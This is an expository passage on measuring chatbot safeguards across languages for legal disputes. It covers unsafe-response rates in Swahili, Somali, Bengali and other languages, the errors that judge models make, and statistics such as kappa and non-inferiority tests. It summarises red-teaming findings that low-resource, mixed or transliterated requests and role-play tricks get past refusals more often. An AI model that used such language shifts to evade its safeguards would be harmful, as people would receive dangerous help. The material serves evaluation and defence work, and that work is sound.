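A deployer whose chatbot runs on a model like Grok could argue that its Swahili-speaking users are better protected than its English-speaking ones. That would be a good defense against a claim of discrimination, but a weaker one against a claim that the safeguard was inadequate, because Grok still gave unsafe answers to 14.7% of the requests in Swahili.

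### Separating the causes of an unsafe answer

An unsafe-response rate does not reveal whether the model, the language or the particular request is to blame. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the AI models are the pupils, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct:

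P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with zero becoming 50%. The other terms are:

- θ, how safe the model is in general
- δ, how much safer or less safe that model is in this language
- β, how hard the request is to handle safely in English
- γ, how much harder the language makes requests for models in general
- τ, how much harder this request is in this language, once the other terms have been taken into account
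- α, how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose that α is 2, θ is 1 and β is 0. The chance of a safe answer in English is then σ(2), or 88%. Now suppose that in Swahili δ is −0.3 and γ is 0.1. For a request with no special difficulty in Swahili, τ is 0 and the chance falls to σ(1.2), or 77%. For a request where τ is 1, it falls to 31%.

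The terms would matter differently in court. A strongly negative δ suggests that this model is unusually weak in Swahili, which would help the plaintiff. A high γ suggests that models in general struggle with Swahili. The deployer could then argue that it did no worse than its competitors, although *The T.J. Hooper* shows that a whole industry can be careless. A high τ points to one request, and the cause may turn out to be a fault in the test.

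If every request is harder in Swahili, the statistics alone can't determine whether the cause is γ or hundreds of separate values of τ. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 requests that seemed to behave alike in all ten languages and used them as fixed points. In their tests on simulated data, this selection worked well when some requests became harder in other languages and about as many became easier. But when half the requests became harder and none became easier, 60% of the requests selected as stable had changed, which is worse than picking at random. The team treats this as an extreme case, but it could arise if a model's safety training failed broadly in one language.

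With that caution, the results suggest that low-resource languages cause trouble with specific requests. After allowing for the general difficulty of each language, 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was 17% to 27%. The largest effects were mostly for requests about subjects such as theft, violence and weapons. Only three of the 100 largest effects were for requests about self-harm.

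Some of the largest effects came from bad translations. Of 945 requests translated into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, native speakers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, although Deng and colleagues had used human translators. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ overall, so such errors badly affect a few requests but have little effect on most.

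The models also gave less consistent answers in low-resource languages, refusing a request on one attempt and answering it on the next. If the deployer in the invented case reran the Swahili conversation once and got a refusal, that would prove very little.

### Checks for misunderstanding and judge error

Grok might look safer in Bengali than in English only because it did not understand the requests. Zhang and colleagues had another AI model look for answers that showed a failure to understand, then recalculated the rates without those answers or the requests that the provider had blocked.

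| Language | Grok's unsafe-response rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% |

Grok failed to understand only about 2.2% of the requests in the three low-resource languages, so correcting for this hardly changed the results, and Grok still did worst in English. This evidence is fairly convincing for Grok, the only family of models the team audited. The check could have missed cases where Grok answered on topic but did not recognize what made the request harmful.

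Other models fail differently from Grok. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models with 400 requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and people labelled the answers for harm, helpfulness and comprehension. Most models refused less often outside English. Where a model understood a language badly, it seemed safe largely because it didn't engage with the request. A deployer therefore can't assume, without checking, that its product fails in the same way as Grok.

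The next possible source of error is the judge model, the AI that labels answers as safe or unsafe. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2. To check its labels, two of the researchers scored 300 of the answers themselves, 30 in each language, and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93.2% and 96.6% of them. But native speakers took part only for Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the team relied on Google Translate for the other languages. Agreement was perfect in Swahili, for example, but no fluent speaker had assessed those 30 answers.

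The team also compared GPT-5.2 with judges from Anthropic and Google on 9,450 answers. The judges disagreed most in Javanese, at 16.0%, compared with 11.0% in Swahili and 9.5% in English. For the same set of answers, replacing GPT-5.2 with Anthropic's judge raised one OpenAI model's measured unsafe-response rate from 6.6% to 9.7%.

The measured language gap can also depend on the judge. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports three comparisons of open models, in which the gap between translated and English requests was 4.1 to 5.7 points according to one judge and 3.5 to 10.5 points according to a second. A third judge confirmed the gap in only two of the three comparisons. These models probably did have a gap, but if a regulator set a limit of, say, six points, some of them would pass or fail depending on the judge.

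### Why the results disagree

Even similar models can fail in opposite ways. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compared two small open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, in English and 11 other languages. One refused 94.0% of a set of harmful requests in English but only 74.0% in Turkish, and its refusal rate dropped significantly in nine of the 11 languages. The other refused harmful requests about equally often in every language, but it also refused 13.0% to 23.7% of harmless requests in the other languages, compared with 6.4% in English. A test that counts only harmful answers would miss the second model's failure, which leaves people using languages other than English with noticeably less help.

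Some of the disagreement also comes from the requests themselves. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 English requests from Deng and colleagues for ambiguity, it rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless. One of these asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card online. A model that refuses such a question looks safe in the results, even though its users would reasonably call it useless. The format of the requests also affects the results. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a test of 12 Indian languages in which one format increased refusals without preventing harmful answers.

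The studies differ most in what they measure. The 79% for GPT-4 counts success in any of several languages, Migone counts only requests that were safe in English, Faruna counts refusal phrases, and Oppong and colleagues mainly measure activations. These numbers are not interchangeable. If an expert witness puts all four on one chart to show that the problem is getting better or worse, the other side should object.

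*RedVox* (2026) tested models that accept spoken input. The odds of an unsafe or controversial answer were higher in every non-English language than in English, and the difference was statistically significant for all but German. The odds in Spanish were roughly double those in English, so if the English rate were 5%, the Spanish rate would be about 9.5%. Spoken requests also had somewhat higher odds than written ones overall. A deployer that adds a voice feature for people who do not write Swahili comfortably therefore needs to test that feature separately.

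The published studies are probably most useful to a court as evidence that a deployer had reason to test. They are much weaker evidence of how often safeguards fail in a particular product with its own system prompt and filters. If the deployer has no test results of its own, an expert could test the product with requests like the one in the disputed conversation, provided the deployer has kept the version used in it.

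### A joint test by governments

Several governments have also tested models together through their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that evaluate advanced AI. Singapore's institute led an exercise with partners from Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Britain, France and the European Union. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the group translated more than 6,000 requests into ten languages and tested safeguards against five kinds of harm, including attempts to bypass the safeguards.

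This is a promising model for regulators. The participating governments had no testing services to sell, and because offices from several countries took part, they could draw on people who know the languages. A shared set of requests also lets a regulator in Kenya compare its findings with those of a regulator in Japan. But the exercise covered only ten languages, far fewer than a leading chatbot can answer in.

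The paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, is mainly about AI help with weapons and serious cyberattacks. It treats dialects, mixed languages and changes of script as possible weaknesses alongside translation, so the Forum's members would find it hard to argue that nobody had thought of testing them.

### Dialects, mixed speech and romanised text

There is much less evidence on varieties within a language than on whole languages. Zhang and colleagues tested Arabic and English as single languages, so their results don't include separate rates for Egyptian Arabic, Moroccan Arabic, Singlish or African American English.

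*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* found that most models were less safe in Nigerian Pidgin than in English, even though Pidgin draws most of its vocabulary from English. Requests involving cultural stereotypes were the most likely to get past the safeguards. A deployer would be taking a risk by assuming that safeguards work in a language variety because it resembles English.

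Regional languages raise a similar problem. *IndoSafety* (2025) covers Indonesian along with Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, which many Indonesians speak at home. Sailor2, a regional model, gave unsafe answers to between 6% and 33% of requests, depending on the type of request, and GPT-4o did better on each type. *IndoSafety* also checked which language the models answered in, because a model may reply in Indonesian to a request in Javanese. Results from a judge model that handles Indonesian well could then mislead readers about how the test would go with answers in Javanese.

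*Minionese* compares standard translation, mixed-language text and transliteration (writing a language in another script) across 18 languages. Each form had a different pattern of failures. Mixed-language requests still got harmful answers even in the languages with the fewest resources, while the effect of transliteration depended on the script. These differences support testing Hindi in Latin letters separately.

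In *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, researchers at Cohere Labs studied Hindi mixed with English because, as far as they could tell, nobody had cleanly answered how this mixing affects safety. They were particularly concerned about a model that local developers are meant to adapt for their own communities. A start-up could adapt such a model for people who mix Hindi and English and find no published result that covers its product.

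Tests that start from English also miss harms that are specific to a place. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a project that collected requests in several languages and separated harms found everywhere from those that depend on local context. A translated test contains few local harms. Even a large translated test in Swahili may leave out a regional slur, a locally sold pesticide or a fraud that works only on a Kenyan mobile-payment service. If the user in the invented case had asked about one of these in the mixture of Swahili and English common in Nairobi, a good result on translated requests would give the deployer little protection.

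## Whether a test is sound in the language it tests

A test is valid if it measures what it claims to measure. A test of a chatbot's refusals in Swahili claims to measure how often the chatbot gives harmful answers to people who make harmful requests in Swahili. Outside English, four problems commonly spoil that measurement:

- A translation error removes the harm from the request.
- The translation is accurate, but speakers of the language would never express the request that way.
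- The chatbot does not understand the request, and its confused reply looks like a refusal.
- The person or judge model labelling the replies makes more mistakes in that language than in English.

Mistranslation and confusion usually make a safeguard look better than it is, so a deployer has little incentive to check for them. Labelling mistakes can make the safeguard look either better or worse than it is.

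### Requests that lose their meaning

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 20% of harmful Swahili requests, but half of the requests in a test became harmless when software translated them. The test will show a rate of about 10%.

Translation errors can be very common, although not every error changes what a request asks for. For *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a set of 45,000 test items in 12 languages, partly by translating English ones. When an AI model translated items without further checks, they found errors in 71% of a Bengali sample and 36% of a Malay one. They then had a model assess each translation and rewrite the poor ones, with instructions to preserve the harmful intent, before people corrected the results. This cut the error rates to 12% in Bengali and 3% in Malay.

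Safety training can also interfere with translation. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes a Chinese and English test set whose makers had to switch to other software because ChatGPT refused to translate some of the unsafe material and altered some of the rest.

Testers who cannot find enough speakers of a language sometimes have an AI model grade the translations. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) did this for conversations and safety rules that Google Translate had translated into 11 African languages. On a scale of 0 to 100, the Swahili conversations averaged 97 and those in Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, averaged 0.38. The team dropped Tumbuka and kept test items in the other languages only if both the conversation and the rules scored above 70. They kept all 435 Swahili items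 but only 98 of the 388 in Igbo.

The cutoff of 70 is based on little evidence. One native speaker in each of four languages, including Swahili, reviewed 20 items. The team then applied the resulting cutoff to the other languages without a fluent reviewer. Discarding bad translations is sensible, but it can change what the test covers, because the discarded items may be the ones with the most local expressions.

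### Translated, localised and native requests

A translated request keeps the content of the English original. A localised request keeps the harmful aim but changes the details, for example by replacing an American bank with a Kenyan mobile-payment service. Researchers often call this transcreation. A native request is one that a speaker of the language wrote from scratch.

A translated test pairs each Swahili request with its English counterpart. If a chatbot refuses one and answers the other, the language is a likely cause. Requests originally written in Swahili have no counterpart, so if a chatbot gives harmful answers to 15% of them and 5% of English requests, the Swahili requests may have been harder to refuse. But requests originally written in Swahili are much closer to what Swahili speakers type.

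Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 sets of test material, 27 of them about safety. Only eight of the 37 consisted entirely of native material, and 25 mixed native, translated or AI-written items. Of the 27 safety sets, 18 made no allowance for dialects or mixed languages. Mustafa and Wu conclude that native material consistently exposes weaknesses that translations miss. One of their examples is FLAMES, a Chinese set that draws on Chinese values such as harmony. ChatGPT broke the rules on 53% of the requests in FLAMES, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese sets. But those two sets also had simpler requests, so local content may explain only part of the difference.

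Tests written directly in a language can also be unrealistic. About two-thirds of the contributors to one Arabic set in the review came from Egypt. Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026), in *AlbanianLLMSafety*, present 2,951 short requests written in standard Albanian, with no systematic coverage of slang or the two main dialects. They warn that the set may therefore underestimate the risks. Their English versions come from Google Translate, and nobody systematically corrected them. In a paired test, garbled English requests could make the chatbot look safer in English than it is and distort the measured gap between the languages.

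*LinguaSafe* combines all three kinds of material, so it is broad, but its scores are hard to compare across languages. On its vulnerability score, where lower is safer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.9 in Thai, 14.0 in English and 24.0 in Bengali. These differences could come from the model or from differences between the native items in each language. Ning and colleagues collected much of the native material from forums and social media and used AI filters to pick out the harmful posts, so the test may be missing harmful posts that the filters could not recognize.

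The vulnerability score averages the rate of unsafe answers with results from multiple-choice questions about which texts are harmful. A model can answer those questions correctly and still comply with a harmful request, so a court interested in refusals should ask for the rate of unsafe answers separately.

*UbuntuGuard* starts with questions from a project in which 155 experts, including health workers, teachers and lawyers, wrote about sensitive subjects in six African countries. AI models then wrote the safety rules and conversations in English, and software translated them, so the wording did not come from local people. Abdullahi and colleagues used the results to test filters rather than chatbots. One of the best filters, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, scored 97 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall, when the rules and conversations were both in English. It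 scored 85 when only the conversations were in African languages and 78 when the rules were too. This is useful evidence about a deployer that relies on such a filter, though poor translations may account for some of the drop.

### Separating language from setting

Testers can handle the trade-off better by varying the language and the local setting separately. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) does this for English and Korean. A team from the data company Scale AI and South Korea's AI safety institute prepared 670 harmful requests in four versions: English with American details, English with Korean details, Korean with American details, and Korean with Korean details. Native Korean speakers translated and localised the requests, and were not allowed to use AI tools to write them. Another 565 requests had no local details, so they needed only an English and a Korean version.

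Contrary to the usual pattern, the average risk score across 14 models was about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding Korean details to the requests lowered it by about another 4 points. So localising a request does not always make it more dangerous, although Mustafa and Wu's examples might suggest that it does.

Much of the effect seems to come from how the team developed its requests. Red-teamers had refined tricks, such as role-play, against American models, and these may have worked less well in Korean. When Lee and colleagues removed the tricks and asked for the harmful content directly, the average difference between the languages shrank to about one point. On these direct requests, the five open models complied more often in Korean than in English, by 6 points on average, while the five closed models from American companies complied less often in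 Korean, by 4.5 points.

A test that translates English jailbreaks partly measures how well translation preserves the jailbreaks. If the Swahili speaker in the invented case had asked a plain question, such a test would be weak evidence of whether the safeguard was adequate for that person.

Whether to test with translated requests or with requests originally written in Swahili depends on the legal claim. Carefully checked translations suit a claim that the deployer treated Swahili speakers worse than English speakers, which requires a fair comparison. Requests originally written in Swahili are better for a claim that the safeguard was inadequate for Swahili speakers, whatever its performance in English. A deployer that can afford only a few hundred of these should probably still write them and use translations for the rest.

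### Replies that only look like refusals

A model that does not understand a request may give a reply that is off topic, in the wrong language or meaningless, and such replies count the same as refusals in the unsafe-response rate. *AfriGuard* calls this "incidental non-assistance" and found that it, rather than explicit refusal, was often why models did not help with unsafe requests in African languages.

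Someone who mentions suicide in Swahili and gets gibberish back has received neither a proper refusal nor any help. Testers can add a third label for such unclear replies. They can also ask harmless questions in Swahili, such as how to cook rice, because a chatbot that can't answer those hasn't shown that it can refuse in the language.

### SomaliBench

SomaliBench is a small test built with both precautions. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Dahir, an independent researcher and native Somali speaker, translated 100 harmful requests from two established English test sets into Somali. Dahir then gave both versions to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the same short English system prompt, which told each model to be helpful, harmless and honest. A fixed version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet labelled 766 of the 800 replies as refused, complied or unclear. It declined to classify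 the other 34, so Dahir labelled those by hand.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Refusal gap (95% interval) | Complied, English | Complied, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 100% | 7% | 93 points (88 to 98) | 0% | 12% | 81% |
| Aya 23 | 83% | 5% | 78 points (68 to 87) | 17% | 4% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 96% | 25% | 71 points (61 to 80) | 4% | 4% | 71% |
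| Gemma 2 | 100% | 60% | 40 points (31 to 50) | 0% | 10% | 30% |

To calculate the intervals, Dahir drew 10,000 random samples from the 100 pairs of requests, with repeats allowed, and recorded the gap in each. The middle 95% of those gaps form the interval. All four intervals are far above zero, so chance does not plausibly explain the lower refusal rates in Somali.

A model can refuse far less often in one language without giving many more harmful answers in it. Llama refused 93 percentage points less often in Somali than in English but gave harmful answers only 12 points more often. Qwen had no gap in harmful answers, and Aya gave fewer of them in Somali. A lawyer who told a jury that Llama's safeguard "fails 93% of the time in Somali" would badly misstate the result.

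Dahir also reread the 30 Somali replies labelled "complied". Only nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali, and all nine came from Gemma. Gemma had the smallest refusal gap but was probably the most dangerous of the four models for a Somali speaker, because its Somali was the best.

Dahir asked each model 50 harmless questions in Somali and judged 32% of Gemma's answers helpful, compared with 2% for Llama and Aya and none for Qwen. Aya refused 34% of the questions. These results support the reading that much of the refusal gap reflects the models' poor Somali rather than a safeguard that fails only in Somali.

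Dahir published the code, the exact instructions to the judge model and a long list of limitations. One limitation is that the English requests may have appeared in the models' training data, which would inflate the English refusal rates. The models' replies are not public, because some are harmful, so an outside expert would have to rerun the test to check individual labels.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

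To check the judge model, Dahir labelled a sample of 80 replies. Six were among the 34 that Claude had declined to classify. Dahir and Claude agreed on all of the other 74.

Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is very common. If two people each call 95% of replies safe at random, they will agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

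Chance agreement is how often the two labelers would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Dahir's 74 replies were 41 refusals, 27 unclear replies and 6 harmful answers, so chance agreement was about 45%. Since the observed agreement was 100%, kappa was 1.

Dahir warns against reading too much into this perfect score. Most of the replies were easy to classify, and the file Dahir filled in showed Claude's label and reason next to each reply. Dahir had also translated the requests.

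Kappa can also be high when a judge model makes the most important kind of mistake, which is missing harmful answers. If Claude had labelled all six harmful answers in the sample as unclear and got everything else right, agreement would still have been 92% and kappa about 0.85. A court should therefore ask how many harmful answers the sample contained and how many of them the judge model caught. Six are too few to show how reliably it catches them, because a judge model that catches only 70% of harmful answers would still catch all six about one time in eight.

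Kappa can also measure agreement between human reviewers. When Mustafa and Wu both scored 12 of the test sets in their review, their kappa was 0.43 overall and only 0.21 on how native the material was. They tightened their definitions afterwards, but an expert who tells a court that a test is "native" should be ready to define the term.

### How labelling mistakes change the rate

A labeller's sensitivity is its recall, the share of harmful answers that it labels as harmful. Its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it labels as harmless. The rate that a test reports mixes correct detections with false alarms:

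observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge model in a test labels 10% of answers as harmful. If its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.95, the true rate is 0.05/0.75, or about 6.7%. If its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.99, the true rate is 0.09/0.94, or about 9.6%.

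If the judge model is better in English, the test can show a gap between languages where none exists. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to exactly 5% of requests in both English and Swahili, then with the better pair of figures for English and the worse pair for Swahili, the test would report 5.7% in English and 8.8% in Swahili.

False alarms matter most when a safeguard is good. If 1% of the answers in Swahili were truly harmful, the weaker judge model would flag about 5.8%, and roughly six out of seven of those would be harmless. The simplest remedy is to have Swahili speakers check every flagged answer, along with a random sample of the rest to find harmful ones the judge model missed.

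### How accurate judge models are

The worst published result is for Arabic. For *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 801 requests in Modern Standard Arabic, and trained annotators labelled the answers from seven models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, used as a judge, labelled about 50% of the answers correctly and identified only about 22% of the unsafe ones. If roughly half of the answers were unsafe, as was the case for most of the models, its specificity was about 0.78. Sensitivity and specificity then add up to 1, so the denominator of the correction formula is zero and the true rate cannot be calculated from the judge's labels. GPT-4o is an old model, and many of the requests were elaborate attacks, so newer judges may do much better on plain requests.

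Results for Indian languages are more encouraging. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), the kappa between a judge model and human annotators on safe and unsafe labels was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports an average kappa of only 0.63 across languages for GPT-4o, but it used four labels instead of two, which leaves more room for disagreement.

Other studies show that judge models are less accurate in some languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) had judge models decide whether other models had agreed to write misinformation. The judges typically agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time, but notably less often in Igbo. Lee and colleagues tried every combination of three judges from a pool of 24. The best combination for the original English requests had an F1 score of 0.88 on those requests but 0.75 on the localised Korean ones. Another combination,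 which included a Korean model, scored at least 0.78 on every version, so a tester may be able to reduce the problem by choosing judges to suit the language.

Specialised safety filters, which some researchers also use as judges, may be no better. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested how well several of them ranked subtle hate speech above harmless messages that resembled it, with 0.5 being the score expected from guessing. PolyGuard scored 0.87 in English but only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin letters, although its training had covered both languages. The test used single messages rather than chatbot answers, so it gives only indirect evidence of how well these filters judge refusals.

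The direction of the mistakes matters as much as their number. When Aziz and colleagues had people check 600 of their judge model's labels in six low-resource languages, including Swahili, they found 45 disagreements. In 32 of these, the judge model had labelled the answer a refusal and the person had not, so the reported refusal rates may be slightly too high. The check was imperfect because the annotators read the answers in machine translation.

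A tester cannot assume that an accuracy figure from another study applies to its own test, even if both use the same judge model and language. *SalamahBench* (2026) found that the accuracy of Arabic judge models varied substantially depending on which model had written the answers. If the deployer in the invented case replaced its model, it would need to check the judge again on the new model's Swahili answers.

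Using two judge models helps, but they can agree and still be wrong. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), which tested different styles of Bengali, Claude labelled 53.6% of 15,822 answers unsafe and Gemini labelled 50.0% unsafe. The two judges ranked the tested models almost identically, so the rankings are fairly trustworthy. However, both judges could still misread the same Bengali expressions, and only Bengali speakers could find that out.

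Few researchers run such checks thoroughly. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 33 papers that used judge models in several languages or in low-resource languages. It found that researchers tended to trust these models too much and usually relied on just one.

Human labels are also open to question. In the hate-speech test, French annotators labelled 55% of the harmless messages as hateful. If Swahili speakers disagree about whether an answer is harmful, the tester should report the disagreement, because the chatbot's true rate of harmful answers then depends partly on whose judgment the court accepts.

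### Questions for the person who ran the test

In the invented case, the deployer might present a test with a low unsafe-response rate in Swahili. The user's lawyer would probably ask the tester:

- How many of the requests did a fluent Swahili speaker read before the test, and how many did that person reject?
- Did any of the requests use the kind of Swahili that the user typed?
- How many of the replies you counted as safe were nonsense, in the wrong language or off the subject?
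- How many harmful Swahili answers did you use to check your judge model, and how many did it miss?
- What did you do with replies that the judge model declined to label?

If the user's expert presented a high rate instead, the deployer's lawyer would ask:

- Did a Swahili speaker confirm each harmful answer without first seeing the judge model's label?
- Could anyone have used those answers, or was the Swahili too garbled?
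- Did you test our product with its system prompt and filters, or only the model underneath?
- How do you know that your Swahili requests were no harder to refuse than your English ones?
- Will you give our expert the full replies, so that someone else can label them?

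## How many test requests are enough

A carefully built test can still be too small to support a useful claim. Suppose a chatbot refuses ten harmful requests in English and the same ten in Swahili. Its deployer can truthfully report that it found no gap between the languages, a result that is easier to get with a smaller test. But a chatbot that gave harmful answers to a quarter of all harmful Swahili requests would still refuse ten out of ten about 6% of the time, so the test is only weak evidence against even a failure rate that high. To reassure a court, the deployer needs to show that any gap is small, for example less than two percentage points, which is harder to do with fewer requests.

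No single number of requests is enough for every claim. Kaye and Stern's *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for US judges, explains that the right sample size depends partly on how much error is tolerable. Safety researchers typically use 100 to 500 examples, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). With 50 requests per group and failure rates near 50%, a test can reliably detect only differences of at least about 28 percentage points.

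### When a test finds no failures

In a small test reported in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Madhava Gaikwad gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of 75 harmful requests in English and machine translations of them in five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, eight in Swahili and five in Tagalog.

Zero out of 75 does not mean that the true rate in English is zero. If the model failed on 4% of such requests, it would still get through 75 of them without a failure about 5% of the time. Statisticians usually treat a result that unlikely as grounds for rejecting the assumption behind it, so the test rules out rates above roughly 4% but not rates of 1% or 2%. For n requests and no failures, the calculation is

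(1 − highest plausible rate)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives a highest plausible rate of about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. It works for samples of more than about 30. Drug-safety specialists also apply it to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, so applying it to one language at a time would not be a novelty.

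Judges may already know from forensic science that finding no errors in a small test does not mean the error rate is zero. Kaye and Stern describe firearms examiners who compared 45 pairs of cartridge cases from different guns and never wrongly matched a pair. Their true error rate could still have been as high as 6.5%.

By the same reasoning, Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a deployer needs 299 requests without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1%, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. These are minimums, and even a good chatbot will often fall short of them. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has only about a 22% chance of giving 299 safe answers in a row. With one failure, the deployer would need about 473 requests in total to rule out 1%. The deployer should set the test's size beforehand, because if it keeps drawing new sets of 299, it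 will eventually get one without a failure.

### Eight failures against none

The Swahili and English results come from the same 75 requests, so the natural comparison is request by request. Requests that the model handled safely in both languages, or unsafely in both, do not reveal which language is worse. McNemar's test therefore uses only the requests where the languages differ. In Swahili there were eight, and the model failed in Swahili each time. If it had been equally likely to fail in either language, this would be like tossing a coin eight times and getting the same side every time. The probability is

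2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.008,

where the 2 allows for a run of failures in either direction. For Tagalog, with five failures, it is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06.

| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 | Rate | p-value against English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0% | – |
| Tagalog | 5 | 6.7% | 0.063 |
| Hindi | 7 | 9.3% | 0.016 |
| Yoruba | 7 | 9.3% | 0.016 |
| Swahili | 8 | 10.7% | 0.008 |
| Bengali | 8 | 10.7% | 0.008 |

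These probabilities are called p-values. The one for Swahili means that if the model were equally safe in both languages, a difference at least this large would occur in about 0.8% of tests. It does not mean that there is a 0.8% chance that the model is equally safe. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so the Swahili result is significant and the Tagalog result narrowly misses the threshold.

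A deployer might then tell a court that the test found no significant gap in Tagalog, which would be accurate but misleading. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, is about 3% to 15% for Tagalog and about 5% to 20% for Swahili, so the Tagalog result is compatible with a serious problem. The 5% threshold for significance is also a scientific convention, not a rule of law. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a case about what a drug company had to tell investors, the US Supreme Court declined to treat reports of side effects as irrelevant just because they were not statistically significant.

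If researchers repeated the test many times, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. The 95% is not the probability that the true rate lies in one particular interval, though Kaye and Stern cite several US court opinions that misread it that way.

A confidence interval also accounts only for chance. Kaye and Stern criticise a federal appeals court for assuming that such an interval accounted for mothers' selective memory of the drugs they had taken. In the Llama test, the labels are a similar source of error. A small judge model assigned them all, and Gaikwad warns that nobody checked them with a stronger model or with native speakers. If three of the eight Swahili answers labelled unsafe were harmless, the p-value would rise from 0.008 to 0.06, the same as for Tagalog. Gaikwad sensibly advises against relying on any single percentage.

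The set of requests also changed after the test. Gaikwad had included 25 requests for copyrighted material but dropped them because the model could reproduce song lyrics in English but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. That is a good reason, but the perfect English score depends on this decision, and the deployer's lawyer would ask whether Gaikwad would have dropped the requests if the results had been the opposite.

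### Showing that a gap is small

A deployer can use the non-inferiority test from medicine to show that its safeguard is not unacceptably worse in a given language than in English, although a court might choose a different comparison. The tester first chooses a margin, which is the largest acceptable shortfall. The deployer succeeds only if the whole confidence interval for the shortfall lies below that margin.

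Suppose a deployer sets a margin of two percentage points and sends 600 requests to its chatbot in each language. If 12 answers are unsafe in English and 12 in Swahili, the gap is zero and its upper limit is about 1.3 points, so the deployer succeeds. If 12 are unsafe in English and 20 in Swahili, the test is inconclusive. The difference is not statistically significant (p is about 0.15), but the upper limit is about 2.9 points, so the deployer has not shown that the gap is acceptably small.

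The size of the test depends on its power, the chance that it will succeed if the safeguard really is as good as the deployer believes. For 80% power at a one-sided 5% level, which allows a 5% chance of wrongly passing a chatbot whose gap equals the margin, the usual approximation is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (margin − true gap)²

where n is the number of requests per language, and p₁ and p₂ are the true unsafe-response rates in English and Swahili. The two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% level and the 80% power.

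| True rate in English | True rate in Swahili | Margin | Requests per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2 points | About 600 |
| 2% | 2% | 1 point | About 2,400 |
| 5% | 5% | 2 points | About 1,470 |
| 2% | 3% | 2 points | About 3,000 |

The last row is the most awkward for deployers, because showing that a chatbot is within the margin takes five times as many requests when it is slightly worse in Swahili.

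This formula treats the two samples as independent. With a paired test, the deployer often needs fewer requests, because some are hard to refuse in any language, which affects both rates alike. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" gain in precision when comparing two models on the same questions. If half of the requests that fail in one language also fail in the other, about 310 pairs would be enough for the first row of the table. The deployer won't know the overlap before testing, so it should run a small pilot or plan for 600.

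The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) covers tests of whether one treatment is acceptably safe compared with another. It normally expects a one-sided significance level of 2.5%, which is stricter than the example above and would raise the number of requests from 600 to about 770. It also strongly discourages choosing or changing the margin after seeing the data. The margin has to reflect how much harm people can accept, and two points may not be small here. If the English rate is 2%, a chatbot could pass while giving harmful answers almost twice as often in Swahili.

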